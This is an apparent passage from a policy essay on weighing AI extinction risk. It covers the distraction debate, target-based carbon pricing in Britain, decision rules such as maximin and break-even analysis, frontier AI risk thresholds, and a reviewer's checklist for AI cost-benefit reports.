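Many critics think catastrophe risk and present harm compete for attention. In June 2023 an editorial in the journal *Nature* called for an end to talk of AI doomsday, saying that "fearmongering narratives" were not constructive, as quoted in *Big bang, low bar*. According to Swoboda and colleagues' summary, the editors' main complaints were that such talk encourages countries to race each other, which helps technology companies, and that it lets a small group of executives dominate the debate about regulation. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru called it a diversion by people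 who were investing heavily in AI. The philosopher David Thorstad argued that it lets companies look responsible while their products do harm, and lets politicians avoid facing their failure to deal with that harm.

Swoboda and colleagues reply that critics have to show that these effects exist, that talk of extinction causes them, and that they reduce attention to present harm. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the alarm. Swoboda and colleagues also note that in 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed laws on deepfakes and vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models.

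The point about causes is good, but it doesn't show that there was no distraction. The evidence from legislation is thin, and a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which does cover catastrophic risk. One of the paper's authors also works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there may be some distraction.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim on members of the public. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, all in the United States except 1,500 in Britain. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions, either all about extinction risks, all about present harms or all about benefits, while a control group read nothing. All participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely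 these were within ten years, and how serious they would be.

Headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently lower concern about present harms. In every group, people thought present harms were more likely than extinction.

One result pointed the other way. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference fell just short of statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. In the larger third experiment, the rating was 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily have been chance, so the earlier result was probably a fluke.

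The experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people care less about bias or lost jobs, at least right afterwards. They are weaker evidence about the critics' main worry, which concerns governments, newspapers and funders. People can rate both risks highly in a survey, but a parliamentary committee with time for one inquiry has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A better test would compare what regulators and research funders did before and after 2023, though it would still have to separate the effect of extinction talk from the effect of ChatGPT.

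*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* also objects to who sets the agenda, criticising wealthy groups in the global North for "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering". The criticism of their focus on future suffering is less convincing when the catastrophe is extinction, since 94 percent of A's weighted benefit at η = 1.4 goes to people on $7,000. The charge of ignorance of actual suffering is harder to answer, because in the example the rich choose the programme and the people on $2,000, who would mostly prefer B, have no say.

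Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public pressure, because people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to imagine exponential growth. They report that concern about AI rises when messages deal with jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, campaigners against extinction risk would win more support by talking about the present harms that their critics accuse them of ignoring.

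## Decide and report when the numbers cannot settle it

The choice between programmes A and B depended on a cut in extinction risk that nobody has measured and on a value of η that economists dispute. Further research may not settle either in time. Climate policymakers faced the same problem in the 2000s, and Britain changed its method instead of waiting for better estimates.

### Pricing carbon by the target

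In December 2007 the British government valued a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted that year at £25.50, rising by 2 percent a year, based on the Stern Review's estimate of the damage. The Department of Energy and Climate Change replaced this method in July 2009. Its *Carbon Valuation in UK Policy Appraisal* (2009) gives two main reasons. First, damage estimates ran from zero to more than £1,000 per tonne of carbon (£270 per tonne of carbon dioxide), and most left out effects such as mass migration. Second, Britain had just adopted legally binding emissions targets, and a price based on damage might have been too low to meet them.

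The new method starts from the emissions target. Officials rank the ways of cutting emissions from cheapest to most expensive, go down the list until the cuts add up to the target, and use the cost of the last tonne as the price. Departments should fund any scheme that cuts carbon for less than that price per tonne and reject the rest. The first central value for 2020 was £60 a tonne for emissions outside the European carbon market, with a range of £30 to £90. The old method would have given about £33.

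The target itself came from a judgment about risk. The government's official climate advisers thought warming beyond 4°C might be catastrophic in ways that nobody could value. They therefore looked for emissions paths that would keep the central estimate of warming in 2100 close to 2°C and the chance of 4°C below 1 percent, which led them to recommend an 80 percent cut in British emissions by 2050. This avoided putting a monetary value on catastrophe, but the advisers still had to choose a limit of 1 percent rather than 0.1 or 5 percent.

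The carbon price changes when the emissions target changes. In 2019 Britain tightened its target to net zero emissions by 2050. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *Carbon valuation* (2025) gives a central value of £273 for 2025, compared with about £65 implied by the 2009 figures. Inflation explains only a small part of the increase.

Stern, Stiglitz and Taylor (2021), in *The Economics of Immense Risk, Urgent Action and Radical Change*, defend this way of deciding, which they call the guardrail approach. Policymakers first rule out every path with an unacceptable risk of catastrophe, then look for the best remaining path. A legal limit on alcohol for drivers works similarly. More than 190 countries accepted the Paris climate agreement without agreeing on η, ρ or a damage function. They only had to agree that warming above 2°C carried a serious chance of disaster and that they could avoid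 that warming at moderate cost.

Aldy, Kotchen and colleagues (2021) answer that the target is a political choice, so the price can change with the government. The first Trump administration had no target, so this method would have given a carbon price of zero. Targets don't remove the uncertainty either. Estimates of the carbon price needed to limit warming to 1.5°C range from $135 to $5,500 a ton, because they depend on technologies that are not yet on the market.

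A target also implies a value for carbon. A government that pays £273 to avoid the last tonne is acting as if that tonne does at least £273 of damage. DECC accepted that any decision to go ahead with a project or drop it implies such a value. Helm (2009), in *Peer Review*, written for the department, concluded that Britain needed estimates of both the cost of meeting the target and the damage from emissions. The first helps officials choose policies, and the second is a check on the target. The American damage estimate of $210 for a tonne emitted in 2024 is about £160, so by this check the British target looks too strict. But British officials thought that damage estimates left out some of the worst outcomes, and if they were right, the comparison is only weak evidence against the target.

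A cost-benefit analysis can become circular if it uses a policy's target to value the policy's benefits. In June 2026 the British government estimated that cutting emissions by 87 percent by 2040 would bring net benefits of £865 billion over 25 years. Evans (2026), in *How UK’s seventh carbon budget will deliver '£865bn’ in economic benefits*, reports that £1,495 billion of the benefits came from avoided climate damage. Without them, the policy has a net cost of £630 billion. Official guidance values carbon at the cost of meeting the target, so the government's case for the target almost certainly relied on the target itself.

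The government's advisers had handled this better three months earlier. The Climate Change Committee's *Supplementary analysis of the Seventh Carbon Budget* (2026) tested its results in ten ways, including replacing the official carbon values with estimates of damage. The benefits were at least 1.8 times the costs in every test.

### Other rules for deciding

Suppose the future is worth 100 units if nobody builds a powerful AI system. If a company releases one and it is safe, the future is worth 120. If it is dangerous, everyone dies and the future is worth nothing. The company could test the system first. Testing delays the benefits, so the future with a safe system is worth 115. A test has an even chance of catching a dangerous system, in which case nobody releases it and the future is worth 100. If the system is dangerous, the future is therefore worth 50 on average with testing.

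| Rule | Release now | Test first | Ban | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value, if the chance of danger is 5% | 114 | 111.8 | 100 | Release |
| Ambiguity aversion, if the chance is between 0.4% and 14% | 103.2 | 105.9 | 100 | Test |
| Maximin | 0 | 0 | 100 | Ban |

Maximin means choosing the option with the best worst case. It ignores probability, so the ban would win even if the chance of danger were one in a billion. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who once ran the White House office that reviews regulations, argued in *Maximin* (2020) that the rule is generally a terrible one for regulators. Sunstein allowed four exceptions:

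- The worst outcome is very bad and fairly likely.
- The worst outcome is unlikely, but so bad that its expected cost justifies removing it.
- The distribution of outcomes has a fat tail.
- Nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes at all.

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would already support action when the probabilities are known. Sunstein warned that, for fat tails and unknown probabilities, the rule is problematic if removing the danger is very expensive or means giving up very large gains. The probabilities of AI risks are plausibly unknown, but a ban might well mean giving up very large gains.

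Banning a technology can also lead to catastrophe. Suppose there is some chance, however small, of a pandemic that would kill everyone unless AI designed a vaccine. Then everyone dies in the worst case with or without a ban, so maximin, which picks the option with the best worst case, gives no answer. Maximin also requires a complete list of outcomes, which Carpenter and colleagues think nobody can write for advanced AI.

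Ambiguity aversion is a dislike of unknown probabilities. In Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler's 1989 version, the analyst keeps a range of probabilities and judges each option by the one that is worst for it. In the example, the worst probability for testing is 14 percent, and testing comes out ahead. If the analyst also includes a forecast that puts the danger at 30 percent, testing falls to 95.5 and the ban wins, so whoever decides which forecasts are credible largely determines the result.

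The precautionary principle, which comes from environmental law, holds that where a harm may be serious and irreversible, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone preventive measures. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that the principle, together with the human right to life, already obliges states to reduce the risk that AI causes extinction. In the example, testing costs 5 units if the system is safe and a ban costs 20. Under the principle, not knowing the probability is no excuse for doing nothing, but the principle gives no way to choose between testing and a ban. A stricter version requires the developer to prove that the system is safe, which no test can do, so it amounts to a ban. Delay can also cause irreversible harm, because people may die of diseases that AI might have cured.

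Break-even analysis finds the probability at which the best decision changes. If p is the chance that the system is dangerous, releasing it is worth 120 × (1 − p) and testing it is worth 115 − 65p. Immediate release is better than testing when p is below 9.1 percent, and a ban becomes the best option only above 23 percent. Officials who disagree about whether p is 1 or 5 percent therefore don't need to settle the question, because immediate release is the best option at both figures. These thresholds depend on the other inputs. If tests caught nine dangerous systems in ten, testing would be better than immediate release at any p above 5.3 percent.

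Break-even analysis seems the most useful of these rules for an AI regulator, because it narrows the disagreement, even though it doesn't resolve it. Ambiguity aversion is a reasonable supplement when the plausible range spans the break-even point, as 0.4 to 14 percent does here.

### Limits on AI

AI companies have set their own guardrails, called capability thresholds. These are levels of ability at which a company promises stronger safeguards before it releases a model or, at the highest levels, before it continues development. OpenAI's April 2025 framework rated a model "High" if it could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm and "Critical" if it could create new ones. It defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Google DeepMind set its thresholds by identifying how a model could cause severe harm, then working out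 the minimum ability it would need to do so.

Company staff chose these levels by judgment, and the frameworks did not state how likely severe harm becomes once a model crosses one. The companies weighed costs, but without figures. OpenAI, for example, reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives regulators a role in supervising such commitments. Its safety chapter covers models with "systemic risk". The AI Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a threshold legislators chose in late 2023 to cover the most advanced models of the time. Companies that sign the chapter must assess the risks of weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.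 They must also define tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. Each company proposes how much risk is acceptable and must justify its answer.

Some researchers would prefer to limit the risk itself. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung call risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but harder to check. They recommend that, for now, companies use risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds.

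Nuclear power and aviation already have numerical limits on risk. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided that a reactor should add no more than 0.1 percent to a nearby resident's risk of sudden accidental death. That risk was about 5 in 10,000 a year, so the limit was about 5 in 10 million a year. The commissioners chose 0.1 percent because they considered an increase that small not to matter much.

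Aviation regulators started from the accident record. Airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible failures that could destroy it, so they divided that rate by 100 and allowed each failure at most once in a billion flight hours.

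The median AI researcher puts the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment within a century at 5 percent. That is about 5 in 10,000 a year, or 1,000 times the nuclear limit. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, which works out to about 100 times the limit a year. Even the lower estimate is far above the limit, so by this standard the argument over p hardly matters.

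The comparison isn't quite fair, since the limit covers one reactor and the estimates cover all of AI. Reactors also produce electricity, which people can get in other ways, and a technology that greatly lengthened lives might justify more risk. The larger difficulty is that engineers can count component failures and flight hours, but nobody can show that an AI system's yearly risk of causing extinction is below 5 in 10 million. A regulator who adopted the nuclear limit would in practice ban advanced AI until somebody could show this.

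### The valuation behind a refusal

An AI regulator who refuses to put a value on extinction still implies one. Suppose a measure costs $1 trillion and cuts the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, and a government rejects it as too expensive. The most that humanity can be worth, for that decision to make sense, is

$1 trillion / 0.001 = $1,000 trillion

or $125,000 for each of 8 billion people. That is an eightieth of the $10 million that American agencies use for a statistical life. It is about a tenth of the VSL that the two-programme example gave to someone living on $7,000 a year.

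The government could reply in several ways. It may doubt that the measure works. If the true cut is 0.01 points, the limit rises to $1.25 million a person, and the refusal looks fairly ordinary. It may have a better use for the money, such as programme B. Or it may count only its own citizens. With 330 million Americans, the limit is then about $3 million a person, still less than a third of the official figure. The arithmetic can't prove that a government undervalues human life, but officials faced with it have to say which of these replies they are relying on.

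### Discipline or false authority

Calculations like this can also make invented numbers seem more reliable than they are. For example, *When Idiot Savants Do Climate Economics*, a hostile account in The Intercept, describes a 1991 paper in which Nordhaus assumed that climate change would barely affect 87 percent of output, because that output came from "carefully controlled environments", mostly indoors. Nordhaus later estimated that 6°C of warming would cause damage worth between 8.5 and 12.5 percent of world output. He told The Intercept that such criticism distorted his work and that his proposals were far more ambitious than current policies. Stern and colleagues say that some fossil fuel interests have nevertheless used models of this kind to argue for weaker action.

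Critics could challenge the 87 percent figure because Nordhaus had published it, and Lashkari could question a step in Jones's calculation for the same reason. If an official only calls a risk "acceptable", critics have no figure or calculation to check.

Frank (2017), in *Ethics of the scientist qua policy advisor*, argues that economists who advise governments have a duty to state their uncertainty honestly, and that those who ignore or play down catastrophic risks probably breach it. But Frank is wary of Weitzman's proposal to put a value on civilisation, which would have all the problems of the value of a statistical life (VSL).

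Numbers probably do more good than harm when readers can change them and see what happens. A single figure for net benefit is probably harmful on balance, and for AI it would be close to meaningless because estimates of p differ by a factor of 35.

### What a reviewer should find

*Eight priorities for calculating the social cost of carbon* (Wagner, Anthoff and colleagues, 2021) called for analysts to make all their assumptions explicit, including the ethical ones. A reviewer of an AI cost-benefit report can apply the same standard to seven items that have each gone wrong in climate analysis.

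- **Scope.** The report should define the policy, the baseline and whose losses count. Counting only domestic damage cut the official American carbon value about sevenfold, with no change in the science.
- **The source of p.** The report should say who made the estimate, what event it covers, whether it is a mean or a median, and how far the policy would lower it. Weitzman's two curves, fitted to the same points, gave chances of extreme warming that differed by a factor of 20,000.
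- **The value of catastrophe.** The reviewer should check how far the analyst has stretched the evidence. DICE extends a curve based on small temperature changes to catastrophic ones, and multiplying the VSL by the chance of extinction has a similar fault.
- **ρ and η.** The report should state them separately, with a value of η for each job it does. The public argument over the Stern Review dwelt too much on ρ. Dethier adds that the same ethical reasons bear on the discount rate and on which disasters to count. An analyst who sets ρ near zero out of concern for future people should therefore have a good reason for leaving out the worst outcomes.
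- **Results with and without income weights.** The report should give both, with the weights on costs as well as benefits. The conclusion of the 1995 climate chapter reportedly depended on valuing lives unequally.
- **Who gains and who loses.** The report should give ordinary dollar figures for each income group and country. Nobody could have guessed from RICE's single carbon price how heavily its Negishi weights favoured rich countries.
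- **The input that would reverse the conclusion.** In DICE, the best policy lets the planet warm by more than 3°C by 2100. Stern and colleagues cite a 2020 study that updated the model's damage function, climate science and discounting, and found that the best policy was then in line with the Paris agreement. For the two imaginary programmes, the report would say that at η = 1.4, without discounting, A does more good than B only if it cuts the risk of extinction by at least 0.092 percentage points.
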